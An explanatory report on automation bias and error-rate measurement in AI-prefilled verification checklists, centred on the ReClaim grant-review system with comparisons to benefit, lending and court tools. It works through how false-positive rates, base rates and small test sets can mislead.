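# Automation bias in AI-prefilled verification checklists: false-positive rates and reviewer over-reliance

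## How an AI-prefilled checklist works

An AI-prefilled verification checklist is a list of requirements that an AI system fills in before a human reviewer opens the case. Agencies use such checklists for grant applications and benefit claims, and researchers have built similar tools for banks and courts. Each item covers one requirement. For example, the name on the invoice must match the name on the form, or the applicant must have bought the equipment after a certain date. The AI reads the applicant's documents, records what it finds and gives a provisional verdict on each item. The reviewer can accept or overrule each verdict, and decides the case as a whole.

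Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025) built a system for a Portuguese scheme that reimburses households for energy-efficient home improvements. Their paper, *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, illustrates the system with an applicant who claims €1,323 when the invoice comes to €1,254. The €69 difference is a defect, meaning a real failure to meet a requirement. If the system reads the invoice correctly, it finds that the amounts differ and flags the item for manual checking. The reviewer then opens the invoice, sees the lower amount and deals with it.

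Now suppose the machine takes €1,323 from the file instead, perhaps because the same PDF also holds a supplier's quotation for that sum. The two amounts agree, so the machine marks the item as in order. The reviewer sees two identical numbers and has no particular reason to open the invoice. If the reviewer moves on, the scheme accepts an expense that the household never had.

Most misreadings of an amount would cause a false alarm, because a one-digit error usually produces a mismatch and the machine flags a sound item. This takes some of the reviewer's time but does no other damage. To clear a defective amount, the machine has to misread it as exactly the figure the applicant claimed. Other items are easier to clear by mistake. One check in the scheme is whether the invoice date falls after a cut-off, and any late enough date will pass, so a machine that reads 2014 as 2018 can clear the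 item.

### ReClaim, step by step

Marques and colleagues call the reimbursement scheme ReClaim. It is part of a Portuguese government programme for more sustainable buildings, has a budget of €30 million, and pays for improvements such as new windows, insulation, heat pumps and solar panels. It received about 80,000 applications, with an average of eleven supporting documents each, or some 880,000 documents in total. Reviewers have to go through more than 80 mandatory items for every application, which adds up to over six million items across the scheme.

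Few of these items require much judgement, because the rules are strict and mostly concern whether one document matches another. Checking them was difficult because applicants sent files in many formats, left out essential documents or filed them under the wrong heading, and entered details that did not match their own invoices.

The system first converts the applicant's form into structured data, with every field labeled, and links each document to the right application. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed, then reads the documents using a prompt that lists the values to find. For one type of energy document, for example, the model must identify which of five kinds of paper it has been given, then return the owner's tax number, the installation's address and power, and the relevant dates. If a value is missing, the model must return "None".

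The system then compares the document with the form. Ordinary program code can do this for some items, such as those that test whether one date is later than another. For others, the system passes the extracted values to the language model again. The system labels an item "No Verification Needed" if the document and the form agree, and "Manual Check" if they disagree. This report calls the first kind of item cleared and the second flagged. Both are prefilled, meaning the system completed them before the reviewer started.

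The output is a written report with three parts, covering eligibility, details common to all applications, and the particular type of home improvement. In the invented samples that Marques and colleagues print, an item typically consists of the applicant's value, the value from the documents and a one-line comment. The reviewer does not see the passage of the invoice that the number came from. One sample item, on the year of the housing licence, gives only the year the applicant entered and a comment that it appears to comply. To confirm it, a reviewer would have to find the licence.

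The system accepts only common file types such as PDF, ZIP and PNG, so roughly 10% of documents never reached the model. Based on the scheme's own totals, that is close to 90,000 files, or about one per application. For each one, the reviewer received a notice that the file held unsupported data and needed manual verification. This failure is fairly safe because the reviewer knows the document has not been checked yet. Blurry scans are more of a problem because they arrive in a supported format and the model processes them anyway. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that poor-quality files hurt the system's performance.

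Everything the system produces is formally a recommendation. The reviewer still resolves flagged items, reads unsupported files, asks applicants for clarification, and does other tasks the system does not handle. The reviewer can also open the documents behind a cleared item, but the time saving comes from not doing so. Rechecking every cleared item would mean doing the original review in full and reading the system's report as well.

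How far reviewers can rely on the items the system clears depends partly on how it was designed. After talking to the evaluation teams, the developers gave priority to reducing false alarms, since each one adds to the manual workload. This is sensible for a busy office, but it can conflict with catching every defect, because a system that flags items less readily will tend to miss more defects.

The other decision was which model to use. Reviewers compared summaries of business proposals from a separate grant scheme, written by GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred GPT-4o's in eight cases out of ten, and the developers then adopted it for all tasks, including ReClaim. The reviewers' preference is weak evidence about which model reads crumpled invoices more accurately.

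### What the deployment achieved

The system processed all 80,000 applications in less than three weeks, at an average cost of about nine cents each. Marques and colleagues report that reviewer productivity rose 20.1% and that the system saved more than two months of evaluation time overall. They also describe the gain as a fall of over 20% in the average time per application, but a 20.1% rise in output per hour shortens each review by only about 17%, and a 20.1% cut in time would raise output by about 25%. The speed results are good on either measure.

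Reviews became only about a fifth faster, even though the developers judged, in a test on 200 applications, that reviewers could skip manual validation for about three-quarters of the fields. Perhaps most of a reviewer's time goes on flagged items and work outside the checklist, or perhaps many reviewers kept checking cleared items anyway. These explanations have very different implications for safety, but Marques and colleagues do not report how often reviewers opened the documents behind a cleared item.

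They do report two measures of what happened to applicants:

| Measure | Before the AI | After the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarification requests per application | 2.13 | 2.05 |
| Share of applicants who appealed | 25.8% | 20.4% |

Clarification requests fell slightly, by under 4%, while appeals fell substantially, by about a fifth. Marques and colleagues take both drops as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes and became more consistent. That may be right, but a before-and-after comparison cannot confirm it. The evaluation was already under way when the system was introduced, so the reviewers had more experience in the later period, and the later applications may have differed from the earlier ones. Appeals are also a poor measure of undetected defects, because an applicant whose inflated claim was accepted has no reason to appeal.

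Reviewers were divided about the tool. Those who had helped develop it liked it. Among those who first encountered it after deployment, experienced evaluators often found it very useful and estimated time savings of up to 40%. Others struggled to use it or lost confidence after seeing it make errors, though these were typically minor mistakes or false alarms.

Much of the case for such a system rests on the claim by Marques and colleagues that the productivity gain came with a "negligible false-positive rate", meaning that the system hardly ever missed a real error. They base this claim on their 200-application test. If they are right, it matters little whether reviewers check the cleared items, because those items contain almost no errors. If the rate is merely low, more than six million items could still include many mistakes, and the only remaining safeguard is a reviewer looking at a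 label that reads "No Verification Needed".

### Similar systems elsewhere

Claims staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) use a tool named Automated Decision Support, which gathers the evidence for a disability claim and compares it with the eligibility conditions. For instance, it checks a veteran's dates of service, or whether a Navy veteran served close enough to certain areas to qualify. Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, told a congressional hearing that employees see screens reading "this has been satisfied, this piece has been satisfied", according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). Devlin stressed that the tool makes no decisions and will not deny a claim.

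The average claim at the VA now takes 81 days, down from 141 in January 2025, but nobody at the hearing separated the tool's effect from that of other changes. Democrats on the committee doubted that quality had kept up. The department's accuracy was over 94% when it counted each issue within a claim separately, but about 83% when it counted whole claims, because one wrong issue makes the whole claim wrong. These figures cover the department's claims work in general, so they cannot show whether the tool helped or hurt.

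The VA plans to expand its use of AI. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony from the chief scientist of the congressional watchdog GAO, reports that the department's list of AI uses grew from 40 in 2023 to 367 in December 2025. Only 28 of these concern the processing of government benefits, and most of those were not yet in operation. But the department expects generative AI to take on document intake and even "preliminary adjudication" of claims. It also has fewer human reviewers. Representative Nikki Budzinski cited cuts of 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, as reported in FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

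In a related system for food aid, Michigan uses software to read pay stubs and other documents into the case file. An AI case reader then goes through cases line by line to flag discrepancies before the state pays out. Staff remain responsible for every decision. *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (Daily Press, 2026) explains that the state has a financial motive because a new federal law ties its share of the cost to its rate of payment errors. That rate does not include wrongful denials, so an agency that tunes its checks to it will have more reason to look for overpayments than for eligible people it has refused.

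In lending, the arrangement is still at the prototype stage. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a tool at Austria's Erste Bank that checks corporate loan applications against 36 internal rules and gives each rule a verdict such as "compliant", "missing information" or "manual review required". In a trial on 11 real applications, the tool marked 290 of the 396 checks compliant. It tends to flag too much rather than too little, which Voboril considers preferable. ReClaim's developers, who had 80,000 applications waiting, instead prioritized keeping false alarms low.

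The Superior Court of Los Angeles has a similar problem of volume. Each year it sends as many as 30,000 debt-collection cases to its staff for default judgment, a ruling for the creditor that usually follows when the debtor never responds. Staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) presents an assistant that gives a recommendation on each of seven requirements and highlights the supporting quotes or tables in the original filings. Reviewers can go straight from a recommendation to its evidence, which ReClaim's sample reports do not allow. The assistant has been tested in a controlled study with law students, but the court has not started using it.

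The work suits a machine because so much of it consists of plain questions, such as whether a document is there, when the plaintiff served it, and whether the amount matches. Schwartz (2026), in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, makes this case from a judge's point of view and wants any such tool to link its findings to the record so that the court can check them. Schwartz also warns that a mistake in a court-wide system recurs in every case that meets the same conditions, whereas a judge's misunderstanding of a requirement affects only one courtroom.

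## What counts as a false positive, and as a share of what

Marques and colleagues describe ReClaim's false-positive rate as "negligible". The meaning of that claim depends on which mistakes they count as false positives and which total they divide by. Researchers differ on both, so two papers can report the same rate for systems that behave very differently.

### Four outcomes for one item

Every item on a checklist is either defective or sound, and the machine either clears it or flags it. This gives four possible outcomes:

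| | Machine clears the item | Machine flags the item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item is defective | Wrongly cleared item | Flagged defect |
| Item is sound | Correctly cleared item | False alarm |

As the invoice example showed, a false alarm only costs the reviewer time, whereas a wrongly cleared item can go through unnoticed.

Published results do not always fit these four cells. Marques and colleagues tested 200 applications and sorted about 7,000 fields into correct results, minor errors, false positives, false negatives and reading errors. The minor errors include some false alarms, so false alarms appear under two headings. Reading errors, which occur when the model cannot read or process a file properly, make up 4% of the fields, or about 280. Marques and colleagues do not report whether the system flagged or cleared these fields. If it wrongly cleared any defective ones, the false-positive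 figure leaves them out.

### Opposite meanings of "positive"

A test result is positive when it indicates the condition being tested for. In medicine that is usually a disease, so a false positive is a positive result for a healthy patient. Voboril uses the term in much the same way for needless flags from Erste Bank's loan checker, which checks for breaches of lending policy. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which tests how well language models judge the quality of written requirements, also counts a flag on a valid requirement as a false positive.

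Marques and colleagues use the term the other way round, so that a false positive occurs when the system "fails to detect an actual error" and a false negative is a needless flag. This makes sense if the system checks for a match between the form and the documents, because a positive result is then an item that passes. When they write that they gave priority to minimizing false negatives, they mean raising as few needless flags as possible, but a doctor would take it to mean letting as few bad cases through as possible.

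Sensitivity, the share of actual positives that a test identifies, and specificity, the share of actual negatives that it identifies, cause the same problem. In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025) used language models to check systematic reviews, which gather and assess the existing studies on a question. PRISMA 2020 is a checklist of what such a review should report, including its search strategy and funding. On 120 reviews, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 49.3%.

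In this study, a positive is an item that the human assessors marked "Yes", meaning that the review reported it. The model correctly identified 95.1% of the reported items but only 49.3% of the missing ones, and it wrongly marked the other half of the missing items as reported. A reader who takes "positive" to mean a missing item would wrongly conclude that the model found 95% of the omissions.

Kataoka and colleagues seem to confuse sensitivity with specificity. They suggest high-sensitivity models for initial screening "to minimize missed items", and conclude that language models can help identify unreported items. By their own definitions, a high-sensitivity model rarely overlooks an item the review reported. An editor looking for unreported items would want high specificity.

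Naming the outcomes directly is safer. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of whether AI reviewers notice rules that are no longer in force, counts "caught and missed faults, flagged and passed correct answers". "Wrongly cleared item" and "false alarm" are equally clear, even to readers who don't know what the test was looking for.

### The same seven mistakes as 0.1% or 5%

Suppose a machine checks 7,000 items, of which 140 are defective. It flags 133 of the defects, wrongly clears the other seven and raises 300 false alarms. It has then flagged 433 items and cleared 6,567. These numbers are invented, but they show how far apart the possible error rates can be:

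| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly cleared items as a share of all items | 7 ÷ 7,000 | 0.1% |
| Wrongly cleared items as a share of cleared items | 7 ÷ 6,567 | 0.11% |
| Wrongly cleared items as a share of defective items | 7 ÷ 140 | 5% |
| False alarms as a share of sound items | 300 ÷ 6,860 | 4.4% |
| False alarms as a share of flagged items | 300 ÷ 433 | 69% |

A reviewer deciding whether to accept a "No Verification Needed" label would want to know the share of cleared items that are defective, which is about one in 940. An agency assessing how well the machine finds defects needs the machine miss rate, the share of defective items that the machine clears, which is one in 20.

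The two rates near 0.1% are so low partly because nearly all the items are sound. A machine that cleared everything without reading any documents would be wrong on only 2% of items. Its 98% accuracy would be higher than the 95.6% of the machine in the example, which makes 307 mistakes, counting both kinds. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* addresses this problem by subtracting the share of correct answers that a reviewer flags from the share of faults that it catches. On that measure, the machine in the example scores about 91 percentage points, and a machine that cleared everything or flagged everything would score zero.

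ReClaim's published rate is a share of all fields in the test. Marques and colleagues do not report how many of those fields were defective, so nobody can calculate the machine miss rate from their paper. A negligible share of all fields is consistent with either a low or a high miss rate, even in a much larger test set.

The rate also changes if the agency counts applications instead of items. With 80 items per application, 7,000 items make up about 88 applications. If the seven mistakes fall in seven different applications, 8% of applications contain a wrongly cleared item.

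In *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications*, Chai, Wang and Wang (2025) tested a checker from the patent-software company Patsnap on 10,841 sentences, of which 543 broke drafting rules. The checker caught all 543 and wrongly flagged about 53 compliant sentences. Chai and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged 0.51% of the compliant sentences, but they also cite an "8.83% false positive rate", which counts the same false alarms as a share of all flags.

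A false-positive rate calculated as a share of flags can rise while the number of false alarms falls. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured what share of AI reviewers' flags on scientific papers were clearly false. When a long, structured prompt replaced a one-sentence request, false alarms from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of machine-learning papers fell from 12 to nine. But its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so its false-positive rate rose from about 9% to 13%.

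All these rates describe the machine alone. If a reviewer corrects two of the seven wrongly cleared items in the example, the catch rate is 29% and five errors remain. The reviewer may also overrule the machine when it was right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, proposes reporting the two kinds of reviewer error separately, as a false-accept rate on machine errors and a false-correction rate on correct outputs.

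### How the share of defects changes the rate

The error rate among cleared items depends on the applications as well as the machine. Let *p* be the share of items that are defective, also known as the base rate. Let *m* be the machine miss rate and *f* the share of sound items that the machine flags. Then:

- wrongly cleared items as a share of all items = *p* × *m*
- wrongly cleared items as a share of cleared items = (*p* × *m*) ÷ (*p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*))

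The next table uses the same machine as the example (*m* = 5%, *f* = 4.4%) and changes only the number of defects among the 7,000 items.

| Defective items | Wrongly cleared items | Share of cleared items that are defective | Share of flags that are false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (0.3%) | 1 | 0.015% | 94% |
| 140 (2%) | 7 | 0.11% | 69% |
| 700 (10%) | 35 | 0.58% | 29% |

The error rate among cleared items is nearly 40 times higher in the bottom row than in the top row, although the machine performs equally well in both. An agency that tests its system on a batch of careful applications could therefore get a low error rate that would not hold for a batch with more defects. In practice the miss rate may change too, because new applicants may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

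When defects are rare, a model can miss many of them and still be wrong on few of the items it clears. The PRISMA study's published figures imply that about 37% of the items were unreported, which means that nearly a quarter of the items Qwen3-Max cleared were defective. If only 2% of items had been unreported, the same model would have been wrong on about 1% of the items it cleared, even though it would still have missed half of the defects.

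The base rate also depends on what the evaluators count as a defect. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that the Los Angeles court had granted. They found that 4% of cases had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, another 10% had inconsistencies that called for a smaller award, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. The base rate would be much lower if evaluators counted only the most serious defects.

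### Where to set the flagging threshold

A system's developers can usually choose how readily it flags an item. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Singaporean bank OCBC that estimates the probability that a model has read each value on a document correctly. The system approves a value without human review if this probability is above a threshold. The developers set the threshold on a separate batch of documents so that errors among the approved values stay within a limit the operator chooses. With a limit of 10%, the system approved 49–72% of values across three public datasets and left the rest for people to check.

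Jin and colleagues treat a wrong approval as a serious compliance error and a needless review as a minor problem, so they set a limit on the error rate first and accept whatever workload follows. However, that limit applies to misread values, which do not necessarily hide a defect in the claim.

A system can have a threshold without producing a score. In one of ReClaim's invented sample reports, the system flags an address because one document gives the door number as 17 and another as 18B. If the developers told it to overlook small differences in addresses, it would raise fewer false alarms over typing mistakes, but it would also be more likely to clear documents for the flat next door.

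Suppose that changes of this sort reduce the false alarms in the 7,000-item example from 300 to 100, but increase the wrongly cleared items from seven to 28. Reviewers now have 212 flags to check, about half as many as before. The machine makes fewer mistakes overall, so its accuracy rises from 95.6% to 98.2%, but its miss rate also rises, from 5% to 20%. An office that tracked only workload and accuracy would think the system had improved.

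Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. The office avoids 200 false alarms but misses 21 more defects, so it avoids between nine and ten false alarms for each additional miss. If a false alarm takes three minutes to resolve, the office saves just under half an hour for each additional defect it misses. That may be acceptable if the defect is a €69 overpayment, but probably not if the household never qualified. Besides taking time, false alarms may affect how far reviewers trust the system.

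*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a way to make this choice explicit. The operator decides how to weigh remaining errors against review effort and caps the share of documents that staff can review. Developers then choose a threshold on one set of documents and test it on another. If no threshold meets the requirements, the system should not process documents on its own, and the developers may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

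Prioritizing fewer false alarms may have led ReClaim to wrongly clear more items, but there is no evidence that it did. Marques and colleagues do not publish results from before and after any change in how readily the system flags items. They also say they chose top-performing commercial models, which could reduce both kinds of mistake. Still, reviewers can complain about false alarms but not about defects they never notice, so a team that adjusts its system in response to complaints will tend to make it flag less.

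By Voboril's account, the loan checker instead flags too much. The 11 loan applications in its trial contained 13 known policy exceptions, which are departures from the rules that staff may allow but must document. The tool flagged 11 of the 13. It identified another but passed the item because the application already mentioned the exception, which is arguably not a mistake. For the last, it could not determine whether the conditions listed at the end of the application belonged to the new loan or an earlier one.

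The tool also found exceptions that staff had overlooked, so the 13 known cases were not a complete list of defects. Voboril reviewed selected findings with an expert but did not classify all of them as right or wrong. The view that the tool flags too much rather than too little is therefore based on examples, and nobody has measured how many of the 290 "compliant" verdicts were wrong.

Kataoka and colleagues provide better evidence of the trade-off, because they ran ten models on the same ten reviews. These two OpenAI models, both since surpassed, were at opposite ends:

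| Model | Share of reported items flagged (false alarms) | Share of unreported items cleared (machine miss rate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 | 22.8% | 14.3% |

An editor who mainly wanted to avoid false alarms would choose GPT-4o and miss two-thirds of the omissions. ReClaim also uses GPT-4o, but these figures don't carry over to it, because judging whether a paper describes its methods properly is a much vaguer task than comparing two amounts on an invoice.

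A single miss rate can also hide large differences between items. In the larger test, 92 of the 120 reviews did not explain how the researchers had tabulated or displayed their results. Qwen3-Max marked this item as reported in every review, so it wrongly cleared all 92 and its verdict on the item was worthless. By contrast, it wrongly cleared only two of the 77 reviews that did not report how certain their evidence was. An editor who knew this could check the first item by hand every time and rely on the model for the second, but the overall miss rate of 50.7% does not show the difference.

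## Why a low error rate on a small test set proves little

The evidence that ReClaim rarely misses a defect comes from a single test on 200 applications and about 7,000 fields. Marques and colleagues spread the applications evenly across the types of home improvement. They found 88% of the outputs accurate, judged that about 76% of the verifications needed no human, and described wrongly cleared items as "rare".

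The text gives no exact figure. A bar chart in the published paper shows the share as 0%, but it shows only whole percentages, so the count could be from zero to 34 fields. The word "rare" suggests there were at least a few. If there were 34, each in a different application, 17% of the applications in the test contained a wrongly cleared item.

The 76% figure also needs care. Marques and colleagues counted a verification as needing no human if it was correct, or if it was wrong in a way a reviewer would recognise at once, such as a misplaced digit. They had checked which outputs were correct, but a reviewer who sees "No Verification Needed" on a live application doesn't know whether the output is correct. The share also varied across the report, from 84% for the eligibility checks to 67% for the checks specific to each type of improvement.

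Seven thousand fields from 200 applications is 35 per application, but the checklist has more than 80 mandatory items. Marques and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have scored only part of each report, or some items may have no automated check.

Others can easily leave out these details when they cite the result. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, presents the result as evidence for using AI in innovation funding and repeats the "negligible" rate without mentioning the test set.

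### What no errors in 200 applications would mean

Even if none of the 200 applications contained a wrongly cleared item, the system could still make such mistakes. If 1% of all applications contained one, a random sample of 200 would include none of them about 13% of the time.

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, let *r* be the true share of applications with a wrongly cleared item, and *n* the number of applications in the test.

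- The chance that a single application is clean is 1 − *r*, so the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.
- By convention, the upper limit is the rate at which a completely clean test would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).
- When *r* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *r* is close to −*r*. The logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So *r* is approximately 3/*n*.

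For 200 clean applications, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the error rate, or 1,200 of ReClaim's 80,000. The exact formula gives 1.49%.

The rule comes from medicine, where a new procedure can look safe because few patients have had it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder mainly for surgeons, traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, who asked whether everything is all right if nothing has gone wrong. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 clean trials to show that a rate is below 10%, 299 to show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. To show that fewer than 80 ReClaim applications contained a wrongly cleared item, the developers would have needed about 3,000 clean applications, 15 times as many as they tested.

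Software sometimes gives a higher limit for the same data. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that GraphPad's program leaves a 2.5% chance above the upper limit instead of 5%, which raises the limit to 1.8% for 200 clean applications.

An upper limit is not a best estimate, so this does not mean that 1,200 applications probably contained a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that treating an upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in later decisions. They prefer to combine the test result with whatever else is known. For ReClaim, that could include earlier trials of the same checks, but also the 4% of fields with reading errors, which is a reason for less confidence.

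A clean test of 200 applications is still decent evidence against a bad system, but it can hardly distinguish a good system from a very good one. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far our beliefs should shift when testers try to provoke harmful outputs from a model and find none. The same calculation works here. If we are unsure whether 1% or 0.5% of applications contain a wrongly cleared item, 200 clean applications shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 2.7. If we are choosing between 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.1.

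If the test found one error, *First time seeing a rare event* (2023) gives a plausible range for the true error rate of roughly 0.1/*n* to 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases tested. One bad application in 200 would therefore be consistent with between 40 and about 1,900 bad applications in the whole scheme.

### Seven misses among 140 defects

When a test does find errors, the estimate needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, and the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval provides both. The invented machine from the previous section wrongly cleared seven of 140 defects, a machine miss rate of 5% in the test. The lower limit is roughly 2%, the rate at which seven or more misses would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is roughly 10%, the rate at which seven or fewer misses would happen only 2.5% of the time.

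At 80 items per application, ReClaim's 80,000 applications contain 6.4 million items. If 2% are defective, as in the example, there are 128,000 defects in total:

| Machine miss rate | Wrongly cleared items in the whole scheme |
| --- | --- |
| 2% (lower limit) | about 2,600 |
| 5% (test result) | 6,400 |
| 10% (upper limit) | about 12,800 |

Even at the lower limit, there would be thousands of defects that only a reviewer could catch. The agency could not tell from the test whether to expect 2,600 or five times as many.

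The more familiar way to calculate error bars works badly here. It sets the limits about two standard errors above and below the observed rate. For seven misses in 140, that gives 1.4% to 8.6%, and the upper limit is too low. With no misses, both limits are zero, as if the test had proved the machine perfect. *Position* (2025), a paper on error bars in language-model tests, advises against this method for fewer than a few hundred data points.

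### Isn't 7,000 fields a large sample?

Marques and colleagues scored about 7,000 fields, not 200. If all 7,000 were independent and none was wrongly cleared, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.04% on the error rate. Even that low rate would allow about 2,700 wrongly cleared items among 6.4 million.

Errors in fields from the same application are not independent. One blurred scan can cause errors in the invoice number, date, amount and supplier's name. If the system reads a quotation instead of the invoice, every check that relies on the invoice is unreliable. We therefore learn less about the error rate from 35 fields in one application than from 35 fields in 35 applications.

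Recent tests of document extraction show that a single mistake can cause many errors. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial filing with several amendments, where a note explains that a restatement replaces the earlier tables. A system that ignores the last restatement and uses the original table can get 308 of the 3,986 fields wrong. In a broadcasting report from the same paper, missing one cap on a single row makes 21 of 35 fields wrong. In *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) attributed 119 of 497 errors on scanned questionnaires about attention disorders to poor scans, including pages scanned upside down.

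Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, a formula from Kish that *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, recommends for AI evaluation:

design effect = 1 + *ρ* × (*k* − 1)

Here *k* is the number of fields per application, and *ρ* (rho) measures how strongly errors in the same application are correlated. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the fields in each application are either all right or all wrong. Dividing the total number of fields by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent fields that would be equally informative.

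Nobody has published *ρ* for ReClaim, so the values below are only illustrations. They are for a test with 35 fields per application and no wrongly cleared items.

| *ρ* | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper limit | Wrongly cleared items this allows in 6.4 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 7,000 | 0.04% | 2,700 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 1,591 | 0.19% | 12,000 |
| 0.3 | 11.2 | 625 | 0.48% | 31,000 |
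| 1 | 35 | 200 | 1.5% | 96,000 |

The last row is extreme, because even a terrible scan doesn't usually spoil every field. But a modest correlation of 0.1 makes the upper limit more than four times higher. Applications may also resemble one another. If an installer issues hundreds of invoices from one template, the same problem could appear in all of them, and even 200 would then overstate the amount of independent evidence.

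The usual remedy is to analyse whole applications. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends error bars that widen as related questions become more alike. *evalci* (2026), a software library, repeatedly draws whole groups of related items from the test and measures how much the score varies. Redrawing does not help if the test found no errors, because every new draw from 200 error-free applications is also error-free. It is then safest to count applications and use the rule of three.

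*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for testing automated AI evaluators, shows that the upper limit on an error rate depends on what counts as one case. It reports no false admissions among 20 physical components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-admission rate. Counting a component again for each condition gives none in 54 and a limit of 5.4%. The protocol bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the second figure as descriptive.

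### Only defective fields can reveal a miss

Even 7,000 independent fields would include few that help measure the miss rate, because the machine can wrongly clear only a defective item. If 2% of the fields were defective, only 140 could reveal a miss. The other 6,860 could reveal only false alarms, so adding more sound fields would not improve the estimate of the miss rate. The Los Angeles court study has a similar limit, because its cases also contain few defects.

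The 140 defects would also have to cover many different checks. If they were spread evenly over 35 fields, each field would have four. A machine that caught all four defects in the owner's tax number could still have a miss rate as high as 53% on that check. The number of defects per check matters because miss rates can differ greatly between items, as Qwen3-Max's did on systematic reviews.

Sampling enough ordinary applications to settle this would take a very long time. To show that the miss rate on one check is below 1%, the developers would need 299 defects of that kind, and the machine would have to catch them all. If 2% of applications have that defect, they would need to examine about 15,000 applications, and more if the defect is rarer.

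### A test with a different mix of applications

All these calculations assume that the test applications are a random sample of the ones the system will process. ReClaim's were not, because Marques and colleagues spread them evenly over five types of improvement, which works out to 40 applications per type, even though some types are much more common than others. By their figures, heating and cooling systems account for 48.06% of applications and water efficiency for 0.52%.

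The printed shares add up to 110%. Overlap cannot explain this, since each application covers a single type. The excess is exactly ten points, so one of the larger shares may have a wrong digit. The table below uses each share divided by 1.1, which may not be the right correction but is good enough for an illustration. It shows two hypothetical tests, each with six applications that contain a wrongly cleared item.

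| Type of improvement | Share of all applications | Bad applications out of 40, test A | Bad applications out of 40, test B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows | 24.9% | 1 | 0 |
| Thermal insulation | 1.2% | 0 | 3 |
| Heating and cooling | 43.7% | 3 | 0 |
| Solar panels | 29.7% | 2 | 0 |
| Water efficiency | 0.5% | 0 | 3 |
| **Rate in the test** | | **3%** | **3%** |
| **Rate after reweighting** | | **5.4%** | **0.13%** |

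The raw error rate of 3% gives an estimate of 2,400 applications for the whole scheme in both tests. To reweight the result, we multiply the error rate for each type by that type's real share and add the products. In test A the errors fall mostly on common types, so the estimate rises to about 4,300. In test B they fall on rare types, so it drops to about 100.

Spreading the sample evenly was a reasonable choice. A purely random sample of 200 would have included about one water-efficiency application, which is too few to check whether that part of the system works at all. But no one can reweight the results until the developers publish them for each type, and they haven't. Reweighting also wouldn't add any heating applications to the test. Even if all forty were free of errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 7%, or some 2,500 of the scheme's roughly 35,000 heating applications.

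The mix of document lengths can also change the score. In Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues' *ExtractBench* (2026), a test on 370 business documents, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. It would average about 82% on a test set with nine short documents for every long one, and about 58% on an equal mix. For ReClaim, scan quality probably matters more than length. Marques and colleagues do not report how they chose the applications within each type, so readers cannot tell whether the test included the usual share of blurry files.

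A small test can also mislead without any such bias. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) tested models on handwritten patient forms, first on a small synthetic set and then on 49 real forms. Gemini 3.1 Flash's median accuracy fell from 83% to 73%, and the paper attributes the drop mainly to the small size of the first set.

### Tuning, new forms and applicants who learn

Developers can unintentionally make a test too easy by changing the prompt to fix the tool's mistake on a test application, then testing the same application again. The score improves even if the change doesn't help with other applications. Marques and colleagues describe refining ReClaim "step by step" with the reviewers, but do not report whether they kept the 200 test applications separate from this work. If they did not, the error rate in the test is probably lower than it would be on new applications.

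Hsu and colleagues avoided the problem by developing their system on five pages of each form and testing it on another 95. *ExtractBench Pro* has the opposite bias. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested several systems on their documents and made the tasks harder if too many systems succeeded, so scores on the benchmark will be lower than those on ordinary business documents.

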